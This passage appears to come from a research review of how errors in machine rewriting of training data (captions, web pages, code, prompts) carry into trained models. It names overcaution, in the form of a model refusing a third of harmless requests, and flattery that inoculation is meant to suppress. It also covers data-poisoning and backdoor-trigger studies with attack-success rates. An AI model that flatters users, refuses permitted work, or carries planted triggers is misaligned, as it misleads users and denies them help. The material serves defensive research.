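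| Correct sentences | No region descriptions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.270 | 0.281 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.314 | 0.317 | 0.324 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.338 | 0.341 | 0.347 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than completeness. Correct captions with no region descriptions gave better results (0.320) than faulty captions with three (0.300), even though the faulty ones had nearly three times as many nouns. But detail can make up for a moderate number of errors. Captions with three region descriptions and half their sentences wrong did slightly better (0.324) than short captions with no errors.

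The same trade-off appeared with real captioners. BLIP-2's captions mentioned about two things each and were 93 per cent accurate, while uform's mentioned between six and seven and were 83 per cent accurate. Generators trained on BLIP-2's captions did slightly better than those trained on uform's. LLaVA's captions, with about five things each and 91 per cent accuracy, gave the best results of the three, but a LLaVA model also judged the accuracy, so the scores may be biased towards LLaVA's captions.

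These results seem to conflict with the inoculation experiments, where omissions did far more harm than false alarms. Part of the explanation is that benchmarks for image generators mostly check whether the requested things appear, while an omission mainly affects things that nobody requested. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025), a position paper, argues that evaluations should also look for unrequested content. Its examples include a prompt for a horse that consistently produces a horse with a rider, and a prompt for a doctor that consistently produces a man. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

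Omissions in captions could produce this kind of content. Suppose that 60 of 100 pictures of horses include a rider. If the captioner mentions every rider, a generator that fits the data perfectly will draw riderless horses when asked for a horse. If the captioner never mentions riders, 60 per cent of the generated horses will have one. If it mentions half of them, the captions without a rider cover 30 horses with riders and 40 without, so 43 per cent of the generated horses will have one. For most users an extra rider hardly matters, and a benchmark would still count the horse as correct. In alignment training, however, the unmentioned feature may be flattery or cheating, which developers want to prevent from appearing under a plain prompt.

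### Whether generators copy a captioner's typical errors

Cheng and colleagues varied how many errors the captions contained, but not whether the errors followed a pattern. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, came closer to testing this by comparing captioners with different tendencies. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 400,000 web images with each of three sets of captions: the original texts, captions by the captioning model LLaVA, and captions by another, Share-Captioner.

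The hallucination rates were measured rather than set in advance. For 1,000 images, GPT-4o listed the objects each caption mentioned and judged three times whether each was in the picture. The rates were similar, and the original texts were no better than the machine captions. But the machine captions mentioned about three times as many objects, so they contained a little over one wrong object each on average, compared with about 0.4 for the originals.

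To test the generators, Yu and colleagues wrote 200 prompts for each of four kinds of detail and had GPT-4o check the images. "Features" means states such as open or closed. The rows marked "reweighted" show results with a remedy explained below.

| Training captions | Objects not in the picture | Colour | Position | Number | Features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8% | 43% | 27% | 19% | 57% | 36.5% |
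| LLaVA | 17.0% | 44% | 30% | 21% | 60% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 19.7% | 53% | 31% | 21% | 61% | 41.5% |
| LLaVA, reweighted | | 56% | 27% | 12% | 66% | 40.3% |
| Share-Captioner, reweighted | | 55% | 33% | 20% | 64% | 43.0% |

Share-Captioner's captions had the highest hallucination rate and produced the best generator, but they were also the longest, averaging 154 words against 118 for LLaVA's and 10 for the originals. The comparison therefore can't separate the harm of errors from the benefit of detail.

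Both captioners tended to get colours wrong, but LLaVA also tended to get features wrong and Share-Captioner positions. If generators simply copied these habits, the one trained on Share-Captioner's captions should be worse at position and the one trained on LLaVA's worse at features, but their scores on both were within one point of each other. The only sizeable gap was nine points in colour, where both captioners were weak. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two models is about five points, so even that gap is uncertain. Yu and colleagues don't give each captioner's error rate for each kind of detail, and a test of this size could easily miss a small inherited weakness.

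However, training didn't average the differences away. When Yu and colleagues trained two copies of the generator with the same random seed but different captions, the distance between their predictions grew at first and then stayed constant.

Accurate captions can still teach a model too little about a subject. All the models were bad at producing the right number of objects, and Yu and colleagues suspect that numbers were too rare in the training captions. In a sample of 10,000 captions, "four" appeared 482 times and "five" 89 times, while "red" appeared more than 11,000 times. The model trained on original captions counted just as badly, so the machine captioners didn't cause the problem.

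Some hallucinations come from a captioner's learned language patterns. LLaVA described a box of gelatine as containing four envelopes, as printed on the box, but added that the envelopes were probably for mailing. Yu and colleagues tested a remedy that measures how predictable each word of a caption is to a captioning model given only the preceding words, without the image. Highly predictable words are more likely to be invented, so the method gives them less weight in the layers that connect the caption to the image.

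Average scores rose by 1.5 points with both captioners. With LLaVA's captions, colour improved by 12 points, but correct counting fell from 21 to 12 per cent and the FID worsened from 27.3 to 31.5. The average also ranged from 33 to 43 per cent across five settings of the threshold for reweighting a word. The paper is presented as work in progress. In principle, the remedy can miss errors that come from misreading the picture, such as taking a Ducati for a Benelli, because they needn't be predictable from the text.

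### Gender bias and invented objects in detailed captions

The clearest measurements of systematic caption errors come from models that learn to write captions. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) compared four sets of captions for the same COCO images. The first was COCO's own set of short captions written by people. The second came from *CapsFusion* (2023), which used a language model to merge the original caption with a short machine-written one. The third came from FuseCap, which used a language model to merge the original caption with the outputs of several vision models, such as object detectors. The fourth came from ShareGPT4V, which used GPT-4 with vision to write long descriptions, averaging 166 tokens.

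Hirota and colleagues measured errors in each set of captions, fine-tuned a copy of the captioner BLIP on that set, and then measured errors in the captions it wrote for new images. The table gives the figure for the training captions before each arrow and the figure for the fine-tuned model's captions after it.

| Training captions | Wrong gender | Stereotype score | Gender gap in mentions | Captions with an invented object |
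|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0 → 3.1% | 0 → 5.5 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 4.7% |
| *CapsFusion* | 1.4 → 4.2% | 1.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 3.5 → 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 3.2 → 4.8% | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 9.2 → 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.5 → 3.4% | 17.4 → 14.3 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 20.7 → 21.5% |

The stereotype score reflects how much better a classifier can guess a person's gender from these captions than from human-written ones. The gender gap is the difference between pictures of men and pictures of women in how often captions mention an object that is present, averaged over 80 kinds of object.

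More detailed captions were more biased. ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned 62 per cent of the objects in the pictures (COCO's mentioned 43 per cent), but one in five also mentioned an object that wasn't there. One caption for a picture of a girl eating a sandwich added a man sitting on a couch.

Hirota and colleagues report that the trained captioners amplified gender bias by 30.9 per cent on average and hallucination by 59.5 per cent. COCO's captions score zero on three of the measures because they serve as the standard of correctness, yet the captioner trained on them still got the gender wrong in 3.1 per cent of cases and invented objects in 4.7 per cent of captions. BLIP therefore makes mistakes of its own. On these two measures, error rates rose no more between training captions and output with the machine-enriched captions than with COCO's, so the captioners' errors are better described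 as inherited errors plus BLIP's own than as amplification.

The gender gap in mentions, however, grew by 0.8 points with COCO's captions, 5.6 with ShareGPT4V's and 6.4 with FuseCap's, which looks like amplification of a bias in the data. With CapsFusion's captions it grew by only 1.2 points. The stereotype score shows no consistent pattern. It rose by less with FuseCap than with COCO and fell by 3.1 points with ShareGPT4V. The comparison is also imperfect, because the training captions and the new captions describe different images.

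These results belong with output rewriting, because Hirota and colleagues didn't train a generator. The gap in mentions would probably affect a generator in a different way, by changing what it adds to images beyond what the prompt requests. ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned handbags much more consistently when the picture showed a man. The captions therefore omit women's handbags more often, and a generator trained on this data would tend to add handbags to images of women when the prompt hadn't requested them.

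*TextTeacher* (2026) trains vision models using caption embeddings (numerical representations of captions). The paper warns that a captioner's biases could pass through the embeddings into the vision model's representations, where they would be hard to detect. It recommends checking both the captions and the trained model for bias across relevant groups.

### Mixing original and machine captions

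Betker and colleagues mixed original and machine-written captions, choosing one at random for each training example. They did this because a generator can come to depend on trivial habits of its captioner, such as letter case, punctuation, length, and a tendency to begin every caption with "a". A generator trained only on captions that begin with a space, for example, won't work properly on prompts that don't. Including original captions keeps some human variety in the training data.

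"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" compares models trained on mixtures with 65, 80, 90 and 95 per cent machine captions. Each increase in the share of machine captions improved CLIP scores, even though the test prompts were human-written. The researchers stopped the 65 per cent run early because it was far behind, and they used 95 per cent for DALL-E 3. They didn't test 100 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping 5 per cent human-written captions helped.

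Other developers have used larger shares of original text. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a generator that was trained on the alt text half of the time and on one of five machine captions otherwise. Choosing among the five at random worked better than always using the one with the captioner's highest confidence score. *CapsFusion* combines both texts in a single caption, so that a well-formed sentence can keep facts from the original.

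In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) dropped original captions altogether. They trained an open image generator with 3 billion parameters only on public images and long machine captions, with up to five captions per image. They also trained smaller-scale versions on captions from five different captioners and found that the choice of captioner substantially affected the results. Better captioners may have reduced the need for original text, but the researchers didn't test a mixture that included it. Their benchmarks mostly measure prompt following, image quality and the rendering of text, so they would reveal little about names lost with the original captions.

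### Varying caption length

Long captions contain more information, but users tend to write short prompts. In the experiment by Segalis and colleagues, training on short machine captions alone improved the FID as much as training on an equal mixture of short and long captions, but hardly improved object accuracy (79.8 per cent, against 79.0 for alt text). Long captions alone raised object accuracy to 84.6 per cent but gave a slightly worse FID. The mixture did well on both measures, with an FID of 14.8 and object accuracy of 84.3 per cent.

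Zeng and colleagues tested six mixtures of long and short machine captions. The table below shows each mixture's scores on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts about simple objects. For the last column, a small language model first expanded each prompt into a descriptive paragraph.

| Long captions in training | Original short prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
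| 40% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

A generator trained only on long captions did very badly on short prompts. Much of the problem was length, since repeating the same short prompt 12 times raised the generator's GenEval score from 0.17 to 0.49. Zeng and colleagues chose to train only on long captions and expand every prompt before generating an image. But a model trained on 60 per cent long captions did equally well on expanded prompts and more than twice as well on short ones, so a mixture seems safer if some prompts might not be expanded. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that GenEval agrees poorly with human judgement, so small differences in score mean little.

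DALL-E 3 also relied on prompt expansion. On one set of difficult prompts, its images were correct 70 per cent of the time with the original prompts and 81 per cent when GPT-4 expanded them. But expansion adds a second rewriter with its own biases. If that rewriter expands "a doctor" into a paragraph about a man in a white coat, the generator will draw a man, no matter how well its training captions describe women.

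### Lowering the captioner's error rate

In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent tried to remove the errors by improving the captioning model itself, Qwen2-VL-7B. They first fine-tuned it on about 43,000 detailed captions that GPT-4o had written and people had corrected. The model then wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images, and a separate critic chose the best and worst for each image. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which made the better captions more probable and the worse ones less probable. When progress stalled, they generated new pairs with the improved model and continued training.

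They also matched the average lengths of the preferred and rejected captions. Longer captions are more likely to contain a mistake, so the model might otherwise have learned to write shorter ones. On a test set, the share of captions without hallucinations rose from 48.3 to 77.9 per cent. If the final figure applies to all 100 million captions in their dataset, about 22 million contain at least one false detail. GPT-4o judged the captions, so the count would not include mistakes it shares with the captioner.

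The effect on image generation is harder to assess. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the generator Hunyuan-DiT on 2 million of the new captions and report that its FID on COCO fell from 28.8 to 15.5. Their table also has a figure of 21.1, apparently for the original generator with recaptioned prompts. If so, more than half of the improvement came from changing the test prompts, and the rest came from training on the new captions. They didn't compare this with training on captions from the unimproved captioner, so their results don't show whether the gain came from fewer hallucinations.

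### Lost names, facts and variety

A machine-written caption can be accurate and still lose the most useful information in the original. In an example from *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), the original caption identifies a truck as a Legacy Power Wagon Extended Conversion, while the machine caption describes a red truck with a flat bed driving down a dirt road. A generator trained on many such captions could draw good red trucks but wouldn't learn what a Power Wagon looks like.

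Zhang, Zeng and colleagues addressed this by giving the captioner the alt text along with the image. They told GPT-4o to include a name from the alt text only if the image supported it. They then tested how well vision-language models recognised things in 20 categories. Each model was trained on 20 million images with one type of caption.

| Training captions | Plants | Landmarks | Celebrities | Medical | Average of 20 categories |
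|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 37.8 | 36.8 | 22.7 | 41.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B before improvement | 32.2 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 39.7 | 40.0 |
| Improved captioner | 44.1 | 45.3 | 27.1 | 34.0 | 43.8 |

Ordinary machine captions raised the average score but lowered the score for plants, which fits the problem with species names in DALL-E 3. When the captions drew on the alt text, the plant score rose above its original level. But alt text was still best for medical images, and the improved captioner did worse than the unimproved one on celebrities. Each category has only about 60 images, so the scores for single categories are rough. These models learn to produce text, and nobody has run the same comparison with an image generator.

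Machine captions can also make the training text more uniform. Google reports that it used several Gemini models and a range of instructions to vary the captions for its generator *Imagen 3*. Several captions per image may also help when images are scarce. Using five captions per image, Zeng and colleagues cut a dataset from 13.7 million images to 0.4 million with only a marginal loss.

Using several captioners adds variety, since each has recognisable habits. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of three commercial models had written a caption, and it was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Claude often commented on lighting and Gemini on camera angle. After another model had paraphrased the captions, the classifier was still right more than 95 per cent of the time, so the habits include what each captioner describes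 as well as its wording.

Most of these differences disappeared in images generated from the captions. When Tao and colleagues gave the captions to image generators as prompts, a classifier could identify the captioner from the image at most 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by guessing. These off-the-shelf generators had not been trained on the captions, so the result shows only that they leave out much of what a prompt contains. A generator trained on one captioner's descriptions might respond more strongly to that captioner's habits.

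### From captions to alignment prompts

The large gains from recaptioning probably won't carry over to alignment training, because they depend on alt text being poor. Human raters gave alt text an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness, and gave the long captions by Segalis and colleagues 4.3. A rewriter in alignment training usually starts with a prompt that a person wrote to get a response, so rewriting can improve it less and damage it more.

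Caption errors are also easier to check than flattery. People usually agree on whether an image shows a man on a couch, and an object detector can help, but they agree less on whether a response flatters the user. The method of Zhang, Zeng and colleagues depends on a critic that can rank captions by their errors, so a similar method for flattery would have a less reliable signal.

A captioner's style can also spread in fewer ways than a rewriter's, because an image generator produces pixels and can't pick up the captioner's phrases. A language model can pick up a rewriter's phrases if the loss includes the prompt. The response may also come from a model closely related to the rewriter, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, whereas most training photographs come from cameras.

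Aligned models are likely to depend on prompt style too. If a rewriter turns every training prompt into a long, explicit instruction, the trained model may behave as intended when given such instructions but less reliably when a user types a short question. Mixing short prompts into the training data should help. If the training used inoculation, expanding users' prompts is riskier than it is for image models, because an expander that imitates the training prompts too closely could also reproduce their requests for bad behaviour.

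Mixing in original contexts is harmless for most images but can partly undo inoculation. Suppose the rewriter recognises all 300 flattering responses in the earlier example of 1,000, but training uses the original prompt 5 per cent of the time. On average, 15 flattering responses then appear under ordinary prompts alongside 700 clean ones, so a model that fits the data perfectly flatters in 2.1 per cent of its answers to ordinary prompts instead of none. Developers who want the variety of original prompts should therefore take them only from examples they are confident are clean, as stratified inoculation does.

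## Language models trained on machine-rewritten documents

When developers rewrite whole documents for pretraining, the model learns to produce the rewriter's text, so the rewriter's mistakes should reach it more directly than through a rewritten prompt.

### From harmful pages to lessons

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text. They first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and trained a small classifier on those scores. To score the whole corpus, they ran both this classifier and the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on each page and kept the higher score, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

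The treatment of a page depended on its score:

- Pages that scored 1 to 3 went to Llama 3.1 8B, which rewrote them in a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast script or a textbook chapter. Its instructions were to keep every idea, explain why sensitive ideas are sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context.
- Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

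In the full version, the researchers also inserted a warning tag at about 5 per cent of positions in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search method drops the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to this tag.

### Separating rewriting from the other measures

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a series of data mixtures, each adding one ingredient to the previous mixture. All the models then went through the same kind of instruction training, which included refusals. This was followed by a short round of training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that a model carried out after all this training.

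| Pretraining data | Attack success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus tags and the special search method | about 8% | about −12 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rewritten pages then brought a larger improvement than the refusals or the moral lessons. The moral lessons brought the smallest gain of the three, although Maini and colleagues describe it as the largest. The last row combines the tags with a new way of generating text, so it doesn't show the effect of the tags alone.

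The rewriter's explanations may not account for all of the 10.2 points. The rewritten pages also restored subjects that filtering had removed, and the original pages might have helped for the same reason. The unfiltered text included those originals, and the model trained on it was 5.2 points worse than the model trained with rewrites, but that text also included the pages that scored 4 and 5. A cleaner test would add only the original pages that scored 1 to 3 to the safe ones.

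A follow-up by some of the same researchers supports the finding about filtering. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reused the rewritten data but trained only on safe pages for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100 per cent of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the model that saw only safe pages was the least safe straight after pretraining, and the safest were those where the safety data was introduced after 20 or 60 per cent of training. After the round of mathematics training, introducing it at 0 or 20 per cent worked best.

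It is less clear how much knowledge the rewriting preserves. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 34.6 to 33.0 per cent when rewritten pages were added to the safe ones. But Sam and colleagues measured 12.7 per cent for a model trained with all the safety data from the start and 6.0 per cent for one trained with safe pages only. The two sets of scores are so far apart that the testing conditions probably differed. Neither comparison separately measures knowledge of facts that appear mainly in harmful pages, where a rewriter's omissions would matter most.

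### Misses, false alarms and distortions

Classifier misses and rewriter mistakes cause different faults in the trained model. If the classifier gives a harmful page a score of 0, the page goes into training unchanged and the model learns to write such text. The rewriting, refusals and tags can't repair this because they all depend on the same score. The special search method may not help either, since pages of that kind never carry the tag in training.

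The few harmful pages that a classifier misses may also have a disproportionate effect. Suppose 1,000 pages promote investment fraud, and the rewriter turns the 900 that the classifier catches into scripts for teachers. Only 10 per cent of the pages on the subject are still harmful, but they are the only ones that still open like a fraudulent advertisement, because the rewritten pages open like scripts. A model that fits this data perfectly would therefore continue such an opening just as the original pages did.

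Real models generalise, at least in part, from rewritten text to other openings. Maini and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining by giving them the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. A model with standard pretraining completed 44 per cent of them harmfully, and a model with safety pretraining completed 11 per cent harmfully. The refusals and moral lessons used in safety pretraining also contributed to this difference.

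If the model that scores pages for harm raises false alarms, the language model trained on the rewritten pages could learn unnecessary caution. While choosing a scoring model, Maini and colleagues found that Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers had scored 0. One was an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, which opened with a joke about the end of the world. Llama 3.1 8B gave it a 4, citing self-harm and radiation. The researchers didn't use that model for the final scores. If they had, the article would have been turned into a dialogue in which an assistant refuses to help.

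The rewriter can distort a page even when the classifier is right about it. In early trials, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters often left out critical details, and it still lost key points after the prompt was revised. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud preserved more, judging by the researchers' inspection of samples. A model trained on a page with a missing or false detail could be ignorant or wrong about the subject and still sound safe. Tests with harmful requests can therefore reveal what the classifier missed, but finding the rewriter's distortions requires comparing its output with the original pages.

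The rewriting instructions can also affect how the trained model addresses its readers. All seven formats printed in the paper are meant for middle-school children, so the model may learn to discuss subjects such as racial violence as if every reader were 12. Mixing in original documents, as developers of image generators do with original captions, would weaken this habit but bring back the harmful text.

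### Comments instead of rewrites

Another approach leaves each document intact and adds a comment. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model write short first-person reflections, guided by a constitution, a written statement of the values the finished model should hold. They annotated every document that scored 3 or more on the classifier from *Safety Pretraining*, along with a random sample of benign documents containing the same number of tokens. The two groups totalled 51.4 million documents, about 10 per cent of the corpus.

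The annotator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reads a document up to a random point and writes a reflection, which is inserted there. The reflection relates the text so far to the constitution and cites any articles that seem relevant. It can't mention harm that comes later in the document. Reflections average 53 tokens and together add only 0.55 per cent to the training data. The loss covers both document and reflection, so the model learns to write each reflection and to predict the rest of the document with that reflection in context.

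Minder and colleagues included the benign sample so that the persona, the character they wanted the model to adopt, would not appear only after harmful text. The same marker introduces both the reflections in pretraining and the assistant's later answers. Without the benign sample, the marker would have appeared only in harmful documents during pretraining.

The sample also provides a small safeguard against classifier errors. A harmful document that the classifier misses counts as benign, and the sample covered about 6 per cent of the benign text (27.6 of roughly 472 billion tokens). The annotator, a much larger model than the classifier, can flag missed documents that fall in the sample, but the other 94 per cent get no reflection. Developers could count the flagged documents to estimate how much the classifier misses.

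The researchers varied one feature of the reflections at a time, using models with 1.7 billion parameters, to find out which features matter. In one test, the models had to pick the only answer that complied with the constitution. Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

- Third-person reflections and plain summaries left the constitution score close to that of a model with no reflections, and improved resistance to jailbreaks slightly.
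- Removing the loss on harmful documents, while keeping it on the reflections, had much the same result.
- Adding reflections only to harmful documents, or only to benign ones, did worse than the standard design on both tests.
- Placing reflections at the end clearly lowered the constitution score, even though the annotator could then read the whole document.
- Including reasons for refusal did worse on both tests but led to less risky choices in a set of moral dilemmas.

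The third result supports the decision to include benign documents, although using only one kind of document may also have halved the number of reflections. The gain on moral dilemmas means little, because the main methods all scored about the same at this size. In models with 3 billion parameters, trained on five times as much data, the advantage of reflections over ordinary pretraining on these dilemmas grew from about 2 points to 18. The best design could therefore differ for larger models.

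An annotator's writing can still influence a model after later training. For each of five articles of the constitution, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited it. Models that had seen reflections throughout pretraining still cited the article 21 per cent as often as they did after full post-training. Models without reflections never cited it. If the annotator misread an article in the same way thousands of times, the effect of that misreading could presumably persist too. It would also be hard to correct, because the same annotator wrote the post-training answers.

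Minder and colleagues also tested the model from *Safety Pretraining*, which refused 33.2 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 13.6 to 17.2 per cent for their own variants. When they applied their own post-training to its pretrained version, it refused only 17.3 per cent. Most of the extra refusals therefore seem to come from the model's original post-training rather than from false alarms in the rewritten pages.

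### Faults in rewritten code

The clearest measured case of a trained model picking up a rewriter's habits comes from programming. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), Fujii, Tajima and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite Python programs in two stages, first to improve their style and then to make them efficient and self-contained. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B further on a mixture that was 16 per cent code. The two stages together added about 14 points on the programming test HumanEval, while filtering out poor programs had added one or two.

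After the first stage, however, the trained model's score on another programming test, MBPP, fell by about 10 points. The rewriter had renamed functions to follow a style guide. No single renaming was a mistake, but the trained model learned to do the same. MBPP often uses unconventional function names, so its tests called functions that the model had defined under different names.

Fujii and colleagues decided that the mismatch hid the model's real ability and dropped MBPP from all their evaluations. Dropping it makes sense for measuring programming skill, but it also removed the test that had revealed the habit. A user whose existing code calls a function by an unusual name could get the same error.

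They also checked random samples of 100,000 rewritten programs and found syntax errors in 0.73 per cent after the first stage and 0.46 per cent after the second. Earlier filtering had removed programs that didn't compile, so the rewriter must have introduced these errors. The second stage seems to have removed more errors than it added. The final corpus has about 19 million programs (16.1 billion tokens at an average of 835 each), so an error rate of 0.46 per cent still leaves nearly 90,000 broken programs. A syntax check also can't detect a program that runs but no longer does what the original did.

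Fujii and colleagues used two stages because the rewriter did not follow some of its instructions when they combined all 19 in one prompt. For example, it would make a program self-contained without documenting it properly, or the other way round. They found this by reading the outputs and do not report how often it happened. A rewriter in alignment training could fail similarly if it were prompted to describe several traits of a response at once.

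The pipeline also discarded programs that were too long for the rewriter to process, so long programs are under-represented in the training data.

### Shifts in tone

Tone is harder to check than syntax. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked language models to improve short arguments and student essays, then measured how the texts changed. They didn't train a model on the rewritten texts.

The rewrites of English texts were generally less positive than the originals. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model, analysed more closely, made 46 per cent of texts markedly more negative and 27 per cent markedly more positive. The originals were slightly positive on average, so the rewrites overall moved towards neutral. By contrast, a set of short German arguments became much more positive. This may partly reflect the measurement, because the German texts were scored on a different sentiment scale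 and started with almost no positive sentiment.

A change in tone doesn't necessarily change a text's stance. Huber and Niklaus mention that it could turn an argument against its original position, but they didn't measure this. When they read ten texts from each dataset, they found no significant changes in meaning. They did find invented references, which the rewriter added in imitation of texts that cited sources. The rewriter also kept weak reasoning, such as an unexplained claim that self-driving cars might drive down stairs.

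In a blind comparison on other texts, two reviewers preferred the rewritten version 79 per cent of the time. Rewrites with these faults could therefore easily pass a general quality check. Even a rewrite without these faults could carry a preference that no reader would notice, as in the paraphrase experiments with the teacher model that favoured dolphins.

### Whether rewriting removes planted content

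Web text may contain material that someone planted to influence future models. Rewriting could remove it, but a rewriter that preserves meaning would also keep any planted material that is part of that meaning.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase web documents that contained planted content. Claims written in fluent prose survived in about two-thirds of the documents, while artificial strings of text almost always disappeared. In this test, they examined only the rewritten text, not what a model would learn from it. Paraphrasing could also make a surviving claim harder to spot by giving it the same polished style as the surrounding text.

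In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used rewritten data to fine-tune models rather than pretrain them. They studied two kinds of planted examples. One creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The other has no trigger and makes the model more willing to carry out harmful requests in general. The table shows average attack success across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

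| Treatment of the training data | Backdoors | Harmful examples without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewriting with security instructions from earlier work | 42.9% | 44.4% |
| Rewriting with new safety instructions | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| New safety instructions plus similar harmless examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrasing worked much better against backdoors than against harmful examples without a trigger, against which it gave the two Llama models no protection. The difference fits the results of Graf and colleagues, because a trigger often depends on exact wording, while a harmful example without one works through its meaning. Showing the rewriter harmless examples similar to the text worked best against both, but about three in ten attacks still succeeded. Before training on the planted examples, the models had complied with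 about 13 per cent of the requests used to test harmful examples without a trigger.

The harmless examples help because they bias the rewritten text towards harmless material. This bias is deliberate, but it also affects legitimate text. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean dataset with this method, the models they trained on it did at least as well on average across seven standard tests. Those tests measure skills such as reasoning and following instructions, so they could miss a loss of detail on sensitive subjects.

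The same bias towards harmless text could be a problem in a context rewriter. An inoculation prompt has to contain a request for the bad behaviour shown in the response, and a rewriter with this bias might soften the request or leave it out.
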